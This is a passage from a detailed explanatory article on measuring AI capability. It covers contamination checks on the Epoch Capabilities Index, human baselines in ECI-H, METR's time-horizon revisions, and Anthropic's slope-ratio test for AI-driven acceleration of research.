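The secondary test flagged six of the nine anchors it could be applied to. All six have p-values of 0.0011 or lower, so they would remain significant after a correction for running nine tests. Zhu describes the pattern as consistent with contamination, the leaking of test material into training data, but doesn't treat it as proof.

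Other explanations are plausible. Developers reported most of the scores for five of the six flagged anchors, and they may have changed how they ran the tests over the years. That would not explain the GPQA Diamond result, because Epoch AI ran that test itself. Later models may also have gained more in reasoning than in factual recall, which would shift their scores on some tests relative to others without any leak.

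A more basic difficulty is identifying which anchors are at fault. Chen and colleagues explain that adding a constant to the ability of everyone in one group, and adjusting the shift on every question to compensate, leaves all the expected answers unchanged. If leaks had raised later models' scores equally on all the anchors, the audit would have found nothing, and those models would have looked more capable. Researchers who don't know which questions are sound usually assume that most of them are. With six of nine anchors flagged, it is hard to make that assumption about the rest.

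The main test makes it harder still, because it flagged all three anchors it could be applied to, and the secondary test had flagged none of them. Only MATH Level 5 passed every test available for it, with a p-value of 0.059, and that benchmark has been saturated since May 2025.

### The order held and the gaps moved

Zhu then removed the six anchors flagged by the secondary test, including GPQA Diamond, re-anchored the scale and recomputed the price index. The rank correlation across the 496 models on both scales was 0.998, so removing the six benchmarks made no difference by the usual standard for leaderboards.

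The rate at which prices fell changed a great deal more. The table gives yearly declines in log points, with 95% intervals:

| Treatment of capability | All ten anchors | Without the six | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimates | 0.89 (0.59 to 1.19) | 0.38 (0.04 to 0.72) | 0.51 |
| Twenty draws per model | 0.51 (0.11 to 0.89) | 0.34 (−0.17 to 0.79) | 0.17 |

Based on the point estimates, a model of constant quality that cost $100 in January 2025 would have cost $26 in July 2026 on the full scale and $57 on the reduced one.

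The second row uses the method Zhu specified in advance. It draws 20 plausible values for each model's capability, runs the regression on each set and combines the results, so the index reflects uncertainty about capability. The random variation in the draws is unrelated to prices, which probably weakens the estimated link between capability and price, β. With a smaller β, the index adjusts less for quality and falls more slowly.

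Under the planned treatment, removing the six anchors lowers the rate by 0.17, and the interval for that difference includes zero. The evidence that the anchors matter is therefore much weaker than with point estimates. The September version of the paper reported an effect of 0.49 as its central result.

Across 496 models, a rank correlation of 0.998 corresponds to a typical shift of about nine places. But changes in the gaps between models affect prices more. According to Zhu, the six old benchmarks account for much of the distance between generations of models, and removing them changes the scale's spacing. In the three-model example, this would be like moving C from 2 to 1.5.

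Neither scale is necessarily the right one. The six benchmarks supply 707 of the anchors' 783 scores for models from before July 2024, so removing them leaves 76 anchor scores, plus whatever the other benchmarks add, to link old and new models. That loss of data could explain part of the change in spacing, even if none of the six had leaked. Zhu also points out that the list of suspect benchmarks came from the same audit, so the experiment measures how much the index depends on them but can't confirm that they are contaminated.

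Education researchers have found the same fragility in pupils' test scores. In *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K-3*, Bond and Lang (2012) stretched or compressed parts of a reading scale while keeping every pupil in the same order. Plausible transformations of this kind reversed the growth of the gap between black and white children in one American survey and greatly reduced it in another. A price index faces a similar problem because it also measures change over time.

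Other choices affect the price index as much as the anchors do. The September version ran to August 2026 and gave a decline of 0.73 a year, compared with 0.51 when the data end in July. The difference implies that prices fell by about 0.39 log points, or a third, in August alone. But August was the only month whose prices came from live web pages instead of archived copies, and only nine of July's 295 price listings continued into August under the same identifier. The median price change was zero for the 203 models that Zhu could match by name. The November version therefore stops in July.

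The comparison with the agencies' method is more robust than the exact rate. Thirteen of Zhu's fifteen pre-registered specifications show a faster decline than that method over the same months. The two exceptions use 25-month windows, which leave only the first seven months of 2026 to measure. Without the six anchors, the central estimates of 0.38 and 0.34 are still about five times the 0.07 from following individual models, although the interval for the lower estimate includes no decline.

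## How human performance is placed on the scale

A score of 174 gives most readers little idea of what a model can do. The anchors help only people who remember how Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 performed. Epoch AI publishes curves that convert an ECI score into expected benchmark scores, but the reader has to know how hard the benchmarks are. Some researchers therefore use human performance as a reference point. They either enter people in the index as if they were models, or express a model's capability as the time a person needs for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts.

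### Nine groups of people in the index

In September 2026, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab rebuilt the ECI as ECI-H, with H for human. It follows the Bayesian model that Barry developed, but adds nine groups of people as test-takers. The fit estimates each group's capability from published human scores on the same benchmarks. Six of the groups are:

| Group | One of its scores | Who took the test |
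|---|---|---|
| Average Human | 77% on ARC-AGI | Paid online workers |
| Skilled Generalist | 22% on GPQA Diamond | People with or working towards a PhD in another field |
| Domain Expert | 81% on GPQA Diamond | Specialists in the field |
| Committee of Domain Experts | 35% on FrontierMath | 40 mathematics students and experts, all teams combined |
| High School Top Performer | 93% on OTIS Mock AIME | The best student in a training programme |
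| Top Performer | 90% on GeoBench | The game's top player |

The other three are committees of average humans, committees of skilled generalists, and the ordinary students of the same training programme.

Some of these scores come from very few people. Three volunteers supplied the average human score on VPCT, the test of physics problems in pictures. On MATH Level 5, the 40% score for skilled generalists comes from one computer science student. A three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90%. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab classed the medallist as a Top Performer in an earlier version of the index, but the medallist is a Domain Expert in ECI-H. An estimated score of 89.8% on MMLU also moved, from Domain Expert to High School Top Performer.

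The same two models still anchor the scale at 130 and 150 when human groups are added, so a poor estimate for a human group doesn't stretch it. But human scores do somewhat affect the models' positions. If experts do better on a benchmark than the models' results would predict, the fit lowers that benchmark's estimated difficulty, and models whose positions depend on it drop slightly.

The human scores are therefore one reason ECI-H differs from Epoch AI's index. ECI-H also has separate entries for each effort setting and uses a different, larger set of benchmarks, although its single-scale version leaves out eight tests that people find easy.

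The separate entries also affect the upper anchor. ECI-H assigns 150 to GPT-5 at medium effort, while Epoch AI now assigns it to GPT-5 at its best. If the medium setting were one point weaker on Epoch AI's scale, the anchors would be 19 of Epoch AI's points apart instead of 20, and a model at 174 on that scale would score 176.3 on ECI-H.

### Why one scale fails

On a single scale, a test-taker with higher capability should do better on every test. People and AI models often break this rule. Science and engineering graduates scored 98% on ARC-AGI, but skilled generalists scored 22% on GPQA Diamond, below the 25% expected from guessing. Many models do the opposite, scoring higher on GPQA Diamond than on ARC-AGI.

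A hypothetical model scores 30% on ARC-AGI and 70% on GPQA Diamond. The table shows the closest fit to both scores on one scale, with both slopes set to 1 and errors measured in log-odds.

| | ARC-AGI, actual | ARC-AGI, fitted | GPQA Diamond, actual | GPQA Diamond, fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled generalists | 98% | 90% | 22% | 61% |
| Model | 30% | 70% | 70% | 30% |

The fit puts people ahead on both tests, which reverses the observed order on GPQA Diamond. Fitting the slopes as well would flatten the GPQA curve completely, as if the test measured nothing.

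The earlier version of the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's scale, using all 38 benchmarks, ranked average people above both skilled generalists and domain experts. The average people had mostly taken common-sense tests, on which AI models used to do poorly, while the experts had taken difficult science exams. On WinoGrande, for example, a majority vote of online workers scored 94%. Under Ho and colleagues' formula, that result alone would put them at 2.75, above GPT-5's 2.65. Adding guessed scores for the missing tests moved most expert groups back above the average human, who still ranked too high.

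Removing the eight benchmarks restored the expected order, with average humans at 0.55, skilled generalists at 1.54, domain experts at 2.54, expert committees at 2.97 and top performers at 4.53. GPT-5 scored 2.81 on the same scale. The researchers kept the benchmarks on which human and machine difficulty roughly agreed, so the order isn't strong evidence that the scale suits people.

### Four skills instead of one

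The lab's next step was the index with four abilities mentioned earlier. Each benchmark has four positive loadings, which state how much each ability counts on it:

expected score = floor + (1 − floor) × S-curve(sum of loading × ability − difficulty)

The floor is the score from guessing, and the S-curve is the same logistic function as before. ARC-AGI can now depend mostly on one ability and GPQA Diamond on another, so people can lead on one and trail on the other. A strong ability can also make up for a weak one. The researchers tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its skills at once, but fitting it didn't produce a stable solution.

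Each ability's name reflects the benchmarks that depend on it most: fluid intelligence (ARC-AGI and VPCT), scientific knowledge and reasoning (GPQA and FrontierMath), agentic capabilities (long tasks such as SWE-Bench Pro) and legacy question answering (older tests such as BoolQ).

Only 6% of the table was filled, with about six scores for the average test-taker, so the researchers had to add two assumptions. They required domain experts to be at least as good as skilled generalists at every skill, and committees to be at least as good as their members. They also expected each new release in a model family to improve on the last one, with larger gains after longer gaps, but allowed exceptions where the data showed otherwise.

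| Version | Different sets of skills found across runs | Prediction of left-out scores, compared with the final version |
|---|---|---|
| One scale | 1 | −1,000 |
| Four skills, no added assumptions | 2 | −107 |
| Four skills, human order only | 2 | −109 |
| Three skills, both assumptions | 2 | −191 |
| Four skills, both assumptions | 1 | 0 |

(The last column gives differences in log predictive density, where higher is better.)

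About nine tenths of the improvement in predictions over a single scale came from allowing four skills. The assumptions improved predictions less, but without them, repeated runs produced two different sets of skills that described the scores about equally well.

The positions of the human groups remained uncertain even in the final version. In four of its ten runs, the nine groups were on average 2.7 units lower on agentic capabilities and 1.6 units higher on legacy question answering than in the other six, while the leading models' positions stayed the same. Both sets of runs fit the scores equally well, but the best models were above the average human on fluid intelligence in six runs and below in four. The comparison is clearer in the raw scores on at least one test, ARC-AGI-2, where average people scored 60% and the best AI score was 96% by late 2026.

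The agentic scale has the weakest human data. None of the three benchmarks that define it has a listed human score. People's position on that scale depends on a few related results, such as 72% on the computer-use test OSWorld, and on the assumed order of the groups.

### What "average human" means

According to the earlier single-scale version from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, the best models passed average humans in late 2022, skilled generalists in early 2024 and domain experts in 2025. One reader objected that this can't be true in any ordinary sense, because people in all three groups still have jobs. The reader thought the labels obscured the real finding, that AI can do increasingly complex tasks, which METR's work had already shown.

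The objection to the labels is fair. The average human's 34.5% on MMLU comes from online workers answering exam questions in subjects most of them had never studied. A model that beats them knows more of the material, but its score is weak evidence of how well it would do ordinary work. Similarly, every model since 2023 is above all the human groups on the ECI-H science scale, which the researchers think reflects breadth of recall more than an ability to do science. The lab had also warned in its earlier post that scoring at "Domain Expert level" doesn't mean a model can replace an expert. A clumsier but more accurate label would be "online workers on technical exams".

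### From capability to task time

Measuring tasks by how long they take people avoids having to define an average person. METR's time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model works.

To match capability with time horizons, Ho and colleagues fitted a line to about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest:

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

Its R² is 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for the individual benchmarks that had enough data. The table shows the formula's results for their published capabilities alongside METR's measurements on its first set of tasks.

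| Model | Predicted, minutes | Measured, minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 4 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 7 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 8 | 19 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37 | 56 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 43 | 86 |
| o3 | 108 | 94 |
| Grok 4 | 108 | 109 |
| GPT-5 | 181 | 138 |

All three Claude models did much better than predicted, which fits their strength in software. A single conversion from capability to time therefore depends on the mix of companies used to fit it. An error of just 0.1 in capability also changes the predicted horizon by about 45%.

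Epoch AI's rule that five ECI points correspond to a doubling of METR's time horizon describes the relationship "at the time of ECI's launch". METR has since changed the tasks it uses to measure time horizons.

### METR revises its tasks

For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to do the work and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's human time. For each model, it then fits a logistic curve relating the chance of success to human time, and finds the time at which the curve crosses 50%. In latent-scale terms, human time supplies every task's difficulty in advance. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that these professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average but don't know the project, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could do in two hours.

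In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53 others, including 26 whose estimated human time changed. Only 102 tasks carried over untouched. These are the seven models in its comparison with a horizon on both versions:

| Model | First suite, minutes | Revised suite, minutes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
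| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The models rank in the same order on both suites, but GPT-5's horizon went from 26 times that of the March 2023 GPT-4 on the old suite to 61 times on the new one. METR says the new estimates generally fall within the old confidence intervals. The November 2023 GPT-4 is an exception because its new estimate is below 4.0 minutes, where its old interval started.

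The estimated doubling time for models since 2023 also fell, from 165 days to 131, which makes growth about 26% faster. For models since 2024, it fell from 109 days to 89. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but METR reused the old values for the earliest models instead of retesting them. METR also moved to new testing software at the same time. On the revised tasks, o3's time horizon was 116 minutes with the old software and 119 with the new, so the move explains little of the change. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty and so measure a slightly different trend.

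### Does five points still equal a doubling?

The revision was enough to break Epoch AI's rule for some comparisons. The table uses Epoch AI's scores from July and September 2026.

| From | To | Gap on the ECI | Points per doubling, first suite | Points per doubling, revised suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | o3 | 20.9 | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | GPT-5 | 23.8 | 5.1 | 4.0 |
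| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4.5 | 7.8 | 3.3 | 3.2 |

On METR's first suite, the two comparisons from GPT-4 match the rule almost exactly. On the revised suite, they give about four ECI points per doubling of the time horizon, and the figure is even lower for the Claude models on either suite. There were already signs of this in December 2025, when Epoch AI predicted horizons from ECI scores with an R² of 0.92. Aigazine reported predictions of 4.9 hours for Gemini 3 Pro and 3.5 hours for GPT-5.2, whose scores were two points apart at the time, which implies roughly four points per doubling. The prediction for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.6 hours, well below the 4.8 hours that METR measured on its first suite.

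So three or four points per doubling describes these models better than five. The intervals around the horizons are too wide for a more exact figure, and the revised suite can't be used to determine the rate for the newest models. METR (2026) considered the suite nearly saturated by February 2026, and has warned since May that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

This makes a large difference when extrapolating. A model at 174 would have a horizon of about 64 hours based on GPT-5's old horizon and five points per doubling, or about 228 hours based on GPT-5's revised horizon and four points per doubling.

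A change to the index can also alter the conversion. Anthropic computes a version of the ECI that includes its own internal tests. For the release of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic used 11 evaluations instead of 25, and all the values shifted slightly. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* therefore had to re-estimate the relationship between the index and METR's time horizons.

### What a unit of human time fixes

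Time horizons are measured in minutes, which don't change when METR adds a model, so the scale needs no anchor model. Ratios between horizons are meaningful, unlike ratios between ECI scores, because zero minutes is a real zero. If every human time is too long by the same factor, every horizon is too, but the doubling time stays the same.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested this by allowing for uncertainty in the human times. An error as large as the typical difference between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and including failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, the data couldn't rule out the possibility that METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, a bias that would alter the trend.

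Human measurements are also scarcest at the task lengths the best models have reached. METR timed people on 6 of the 14 tasks of eight hours or more in its first suite, and on only 5 of the 31 in the revised one. The durations of the rest are estimates. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives Claude Opus 4.6's horizon as about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, but doesn't take the specific number literally.

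Modelling choices also matter more at that end. METR (2026) corrected a mistake in the penalty used to fit its curves in March 2026. The correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier models' horizons less.

Equal steps in human time aren't equally hard for AI either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the difficulty of the 228 tasks from the results of 26 AI models. Difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A straight line on METR's chart depends on using human time as the unit, just as a straight line on the ECI depends on the logistic curve.

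Which tasks to include is unsettled at every task length. METR (2026) acknowledges that it has not defined exactly which tasks its suite should represent, and that reasonable ways of extending the suite could give quite different trends. For example, all its tasks are self-contained, while most human work that takes months involves other people.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The five-point rule would need to be checked again against the new time horizons.

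The largest disagreement comes from comparing different kinds of work in the same unit. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with figures from OpenAI and Google on their own staff's use of AI. At a success rate of 80%, the extrapolated horizons for the same models were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Conversion errors could explain part of the gap, but probably not most of it. METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, while much of the work inside a company depends on context and judgement. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

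## How Anthropic uses its own version to look for acceleration

Anthropic uses its own version of the ECI to check whether its models are improving faster than they used to. The company's safety policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, and one sign of crossing it would be AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. Anthropic introduced the measure in April 2026, in the system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview.

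The measure, called the slope ratio, compares the pace of progress before and after a chosen date. It divides the slope of a line fitted to the later scores by the slope of a line fitted to the earlier ones. A ratio of 1 means the pace has not changed, and a ratio of 2 means it has doubled.

Anthropic mainly uses the ratio to rule out acceleration caused by AI. If capabilities aren't rising faster, AI can't be speeding them up. A ratio well above 1 needs more investigation, because new human ideas could also have caused it.

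### A sparse link between public and private scores

The Anthropic ECI (AECI) uses the same logistic formula as the Rosetta Stone study. It covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. It treats each configuration of a model as a separate model, but the trend includes only the best configuration. As on the ECI, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is fixed at 130.

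Scores on Anthropic's AECI and Epoch AI's ECI look alike but aren't comparable. In September 2026, Epoch AI put Claude Fable 5 at 162.5, while Anthropic put Claude Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model, at 159.5. The gap isn't evidence of a difference in ability, because only a few models and evaluations connect the public and private parts of Anthropic's data.

Suppose only two models have results on both the public and internal benchmarks. The public benchmarks put them at 130 and 140, and the internal ones put them 2.0 raw units apart, so one raw unit is worth 5 points. A newer Claude model that is 6 raw units above the better of the two scores 170. If the weaker model had been lucky on the internal tests and scored only 1.8 units behind, a raw unit would be worth 5.6 points and the newer model would score 173.3. With twenty models shared between the two sets, one lucky result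 would barely change the conversion.

An error in the link doesn't change the slope ratio if it stretches the whole Claude trend equally. But if older Claude models get their positions mostly from public benchmarks and newer ones mostly from internal benchmarks, the error stretches only the later part of the trend. In this example, that would raise the ratio by 11%.

### The bend at Claude Mythos Preview

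Anthropic calculated the ratio with a break at each of the three frontier models before Mythos Preview. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a third-party summary of the system card, lists the slopes:

| Break at | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

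The highest ratio is the least reliable because Opus 4.6 came out only about two months before Mythos Preview. Over such a short gap, a 3-point error in Mythos Preview's score would change the later slope by 18 points a year.

A single jump can also produce these ratios without any lasting acceleration. Suppose models improve by 15 points a year and one model lands 6 points above the trend. The slope measured from two months earlier is 51 points a year, so the ratio is 3.4. The ratio is 1.8 when measured from six months earlier and 1.4 from a year earlier. We can tell whether the pace has changed only from the scores of later models.

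Anthropic tested the ratio's sensitivity by removing families of benchmarks and groups of models, and found it relatively stable. It also repeated the whole fit for each past release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend when it came out. The card doesn't give the results of that test. The intervals around the scores come from 100 refits, each with a random 80% of the benchmarks.

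Anthropic considers the choice of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty. Randomly removing benchmarks can't resolve it, because every subset still comes from the tests Anthropic tracks. On cybersecurity alone, Epoch AI found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, so an index with many cybersecurity tests would probably show a large jump.

Anthropic accepted that the trend had bent upwards but gave four reasons for not attributing a doubling to AI:

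- Staff credited the main advances to human research, done with little help from the weaker models of the time.
- The bend reflects the work that went into Mythos Preview, so it can't show what Mythos Preview itself contributes to later models.
- Staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic thinks overall progress would double only if that figure were about ten times higher.
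- Early reports of major research contributions by the model shrank when the company followed them up.

If progress grows as a power of researchers' productivity, the third reason implies that a fourfold gain in productivity speeds up progress by only about 1.3 times. But outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic withheld the details of the advances. METR also suspected that the fourfold estimate was too high, which would further weaken the case for AI-driven acceleration. Earlier, METR (2026) had found that a staff survey in the company's February risk report provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its small sample.

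### What later models showed

If Mythos Preview had started a faster trend, the models after it should have moved further and further above the old line. They didn't, at least on the AECI. Here are the scores that Anthropic published in three later system cards:

| Model | June 2026 card | July 2026 card | September 2026 card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 158.9 | – | – |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 161.3 | 161.3 | 159.5 |
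| Claude Opus 5 | – | 162.1 | 160.7 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | – | – | 162.0 |

In June, Anthropic noted that Mythos 5 was about as far above the old trend line as Mythos Preview had been. Mythos 5 scored 2.4 points higher than Mythos Preview had two months earlier, a rate of about 14 points a year. This gain alone was weak evidence about acceleration, because a doubled pace would have added only 5 points and the interval for Mythos 5 was about 8 points wide (157.3 to 165.4).

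By September the evidence was stronger. In the five months since Mythos Preview, the frontier would have risen by 6 points at the old pace and about 12 at twice that pace. The gains within the June and September fits add up to about 5. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview was a one-time event that moved the whole line up.

Comparing scores from different cards can mislead. Opus 5 scored 162.1 in the July card and Mythos 5.1 scored 162.0 in the September card, but in the September fit Mythos 5.1 leads Opus 5 by 1.3 points. Between the two cards, Anthropic added results for Opus 5 on 24 more benchmarks and refitted all the data. The July card may also mix two fits. Anthropic says every new snapshot refits all the data, yet Mythos 5 has the same score, interval and number of benchmarks in July as in June.

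The trend also leaves out models that don't advance the frontier. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 came out after Mythos Preview and were on the old line, but didn't affect the ratio. If Mythos Preview's score was too high by chance, this rule would keep it in the trend and exclude lower-scoring models that might have corrected it.

Underestimating a model is the more serious error when the index is used to rule out acceleration. This can happen when an index has too few hard tests, and most of Anthropic's benchmarks are too easy for its newest models. Mythos 5.1's interval extends 3.8 points below its score but 7.0 above it. General benchmarks can also miss a gain in research ability. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi points out that an unreleased model in the company's August report was only 1.5 AECI points ahead, about a month of progress, but had improved greatly on a test of how well models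 could replace Anthropic's researchers.

METR tested Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 before their release, and Anthropic quotes the findings in its system cards. The results for Mythos 5 were consistent with roughly on-trend progress. Mythos 5.1 did so well in a contest to train a small language model quickly that METR saw signs of above-trend gains in some skills relevant to AI research, although it thought Anthropic might have trained the model for such tasks. In September, Anthropic warned that its indicators of acceleration lag behind events, so a very recent acceleration would be hard to see.

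### Units cancel, but benchmarks don't

Anthropic's ratio doesn't depend on the numbers it gives its anchors. A linear re-basing turns every score C into a + bC, where b is positive. If the score rises from C₁ to C₂ between times t₁ and t₂, the new slope is

[(a + bC₂) − (a + bC₁)] / (t₂ − t₁) = b × (C₂ − C₁) / (t₂ − t₁)

The constant a has disappeared, and every slope is b times its old value. The same holds for a line fitted through many points. In the ratio, b disappears too:

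(b × later slope) / (b × earlier slope) = later slope / earlier slope

A change of benchmarks doesn't cancel in this way. Suppose five models, A to E, come out half a year apart, each 5 points better than the last. The old tests can place A to C, but D and E score near the maximum on them, so their positions depend on a new, harder test. The new test's true slope is 0.20, but if few models have taken it, a penalty on large slopes could reduce the estimate to 0.15. The same difference in scores would then look like a larger difference in capability.

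| Model | Score on the new test | Position with slope 0.20 | Position with slope 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 130 | 130 |
| B | – | 135 | 135 |
| C | 27% | 140 | 140 |
| D | 50% | 145 | 146.7 |
| E | 73% | 150 | 153.3 |
| Points a year, A to C | | 10 | 10 |
| Points a year, C to E | | 10 | 13.3 |
| Slope ratio | | 1.00 | 1.33 |

Both columns rank the models in the same order, but the second shows a one-third acceleration that never happened. Moving the anchors back to 130 and 150 would leave the ratio at 1.33. The price index was vulnerable to the same error when it lost six of its anchors.

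New tests can also favour the newest models' strengths. If developers focus on coding while many hard coding tests are being added to the index, the upper part of the scale will reflect coding more than the lower part does. An acceleration in coding, even if real, would then look like a general one.

### How often the test gives a false alarm

The slope comparison comes from Ho and colleagues, who tested it on simulated data. They simulated 600 models, with capability rising steadily over time plus random noise, and scored each model on a random quarter of 30 benchmarks. In some simulations, progress sped up at a chosen date. They then fitted the latent scale, drew a line with one bend through the frontier models, and counted an acceleration as detected if the slope ratio passed a threshold.

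With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling within two to three months when all the models accelerated. But it also falsely detected an acceleration in an average of 38% of the simulations without one. This false-positive rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the observation period.

With a 38% false-alarm rate, a detection is only weak evidence of acceleration. If there is a 20% chance of a real acceleration in some period, and the method would detect it 90% of the time, then the chance that an alarm is real is only 37%. The simulated models also differ in just one capability, so the 38% doesn't include errors from a changing mix of subjects. The rate doesn't apply directly to the AECI, because Anthropic chooses its break dates instead of estimating them.

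On the real data, Ho and colleagues found a break in April 2024, when the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. The ratio of 1.95 is just below their threshold of 2. With pre-2023 data included, the ratio was about 1.7 and the break came in mid-2024.

The date is a little odd because the first reasoning models came out several months later. Epoch AI has since found that reasoning models brought both a sudden jump and a steeper trend. A bent line whose two parts have to meet can't jump, so it has to steepen early to fit one.

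That later analysis, from April 2026, is less prone to false alarms. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data and compared how well each predicted the following months, so an extra bend counted only if it improved the predictions. On the ECI, the best predictions came from fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models, with reasoning models progressing two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the exact growth rate remains uncertain.

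### The frontier in November 2026

Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 about five months earlier than Epoch AI's September trend of 14 points a year implied. Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied that score.

GPT-6 Astra set the previous record of 169 about two months earlier. A rise of 5 points in two months is 30 points a year, and dividing that by 14 gives a slope ratio of 2.1. Because both scores are rounded, the true ratio could be from about 1.7 to 2.6.

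This resembles the AECI just after Mythos Preview. Two companies reached the same level within days, which makes a fluke in one model's results less likely, but both scores depend on the same benchmarks and the same new fitting method. If releases continued at the old pace for another half-year, the ratio would fall, as it did after the one-off jump in the earlier example.

### Did two scales bend for the same reason?

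Time horizons also started growing faster in 2024. Ho and colleagues compare their ratio of 1.95 with METR's finding that the doubling time may have fallen from seven months to four, a 1.75-fold speed-up. *METR Time Horizons*, an article about the faster trend, uses the ECI as a "sanity check" on time horizons and treats the agreement as reassuring.

The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* disputes this inference. To measure acceleration, a scale needs equal intervals, so that one point means the same amount of improvement everywhere, as one degree does on a thermometer. The ECI gets its intervals by assuming that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve, apart from shifts and stretches. If each benchmark could have its own rising curve, the scores would determine only the models' order. Three models placed at 1, 2 and 3, which looks like steady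 progress, could then equally be placed at 1, 4 and 9, which gives a slope ratio of 1.67.

According to the essay, the choice of curve doesn't matter much for the overall picture. ECI scores correlate at about 0.97 with the models' ranks, so a plot of either looks much the same. The greater worry is that benchmarks change along with the models, because people design tests to separate current models. In 2024, many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared around the same time as models trained to reason.

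By the author's estimate, benchmarks released since then have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones. Without the penalty on large slopes, the figure is about 2. If 2 is correct, reducing it to 1.5 stretches the gaps measured on the newer tests by a third, exactly as in the five-model example. That alone would lower the 2024 ratio from 1.95 to about 1.5, so it could explain part of the acceleration but not all of it. (This is a rough calculation, since the penalty also affects the models' positions.)

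METR's tasks could have produced a similar bend. About a quarter of them are very short software actions, and most of the rest are longer projects. The author notes that models' scores began rising faster around when they had completed the short tasks. Long tasks should separate models more sharply, because a model must get every step right. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a ten-step task 35% of the time, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time completes it 60% of the time.

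Changing all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to successes lowered its time horizon by about 25%, which supports the idea that the two kinds of task don't fit on a single curve. The extra successes made the fitted curve steeper, so it fell to 50% success at a shorter task length.

Of Epoch AI's four measures from April, the ECI, time horizons and an index of mathematics tests showed acceleration, while an index built from WeirdML didn't. This is the pattern we would expect if the objection were right, because WeirdML is a single test with a relatively flat slope. Only one of the main mathematics benchmarks dates from before 2024, and it is less steep than the others, so the mathematics index could have the same problem.

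Epoch AI offers another explanation, which is that WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting developers haven't focused on in training. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes an acceleration hard to detect. Either explanation fits, and the essay's author calls the evidence for a shared artefact far from conclusive. The agreement between the ECI and time horizons is still evidence of acceleration, but the two shouldn't count as independent confirmations.

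### What it can mean for the scale to be linear

Epoch AI calls the ECI linear, but accepts that other things people care about may not rise in proportion to it. The ECI is linear by construction on any one benchmark, because each extra point multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. That factor differs between benchmarks. Based on the slopes given earlier, ten more points multiply the odds by about 8 on ARC-AGI but only about 2.2 on WeirdML.

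If all benchmarks had the same slope, a point would mean the same change in the odds of a correct answer everywhere on the scale. Even then, according to the essay, the steps would be equal only in answering benchmark questions, and might not be equal in mathematical ability, for instance.

"Linear" could also mean that equal steps are equally useful, or that they take equal effort to achieve. Neither follows from the formula, so both need evidence from outside the benchmarks. The relationship with time horizons gives some support, since equal steps in capability correspond to multiplying task length by the same factor. But this support depends on comparing task lengths by ratio rather than by difference. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719, so that one update added 426 minutes, more than all earlier progress in AI.

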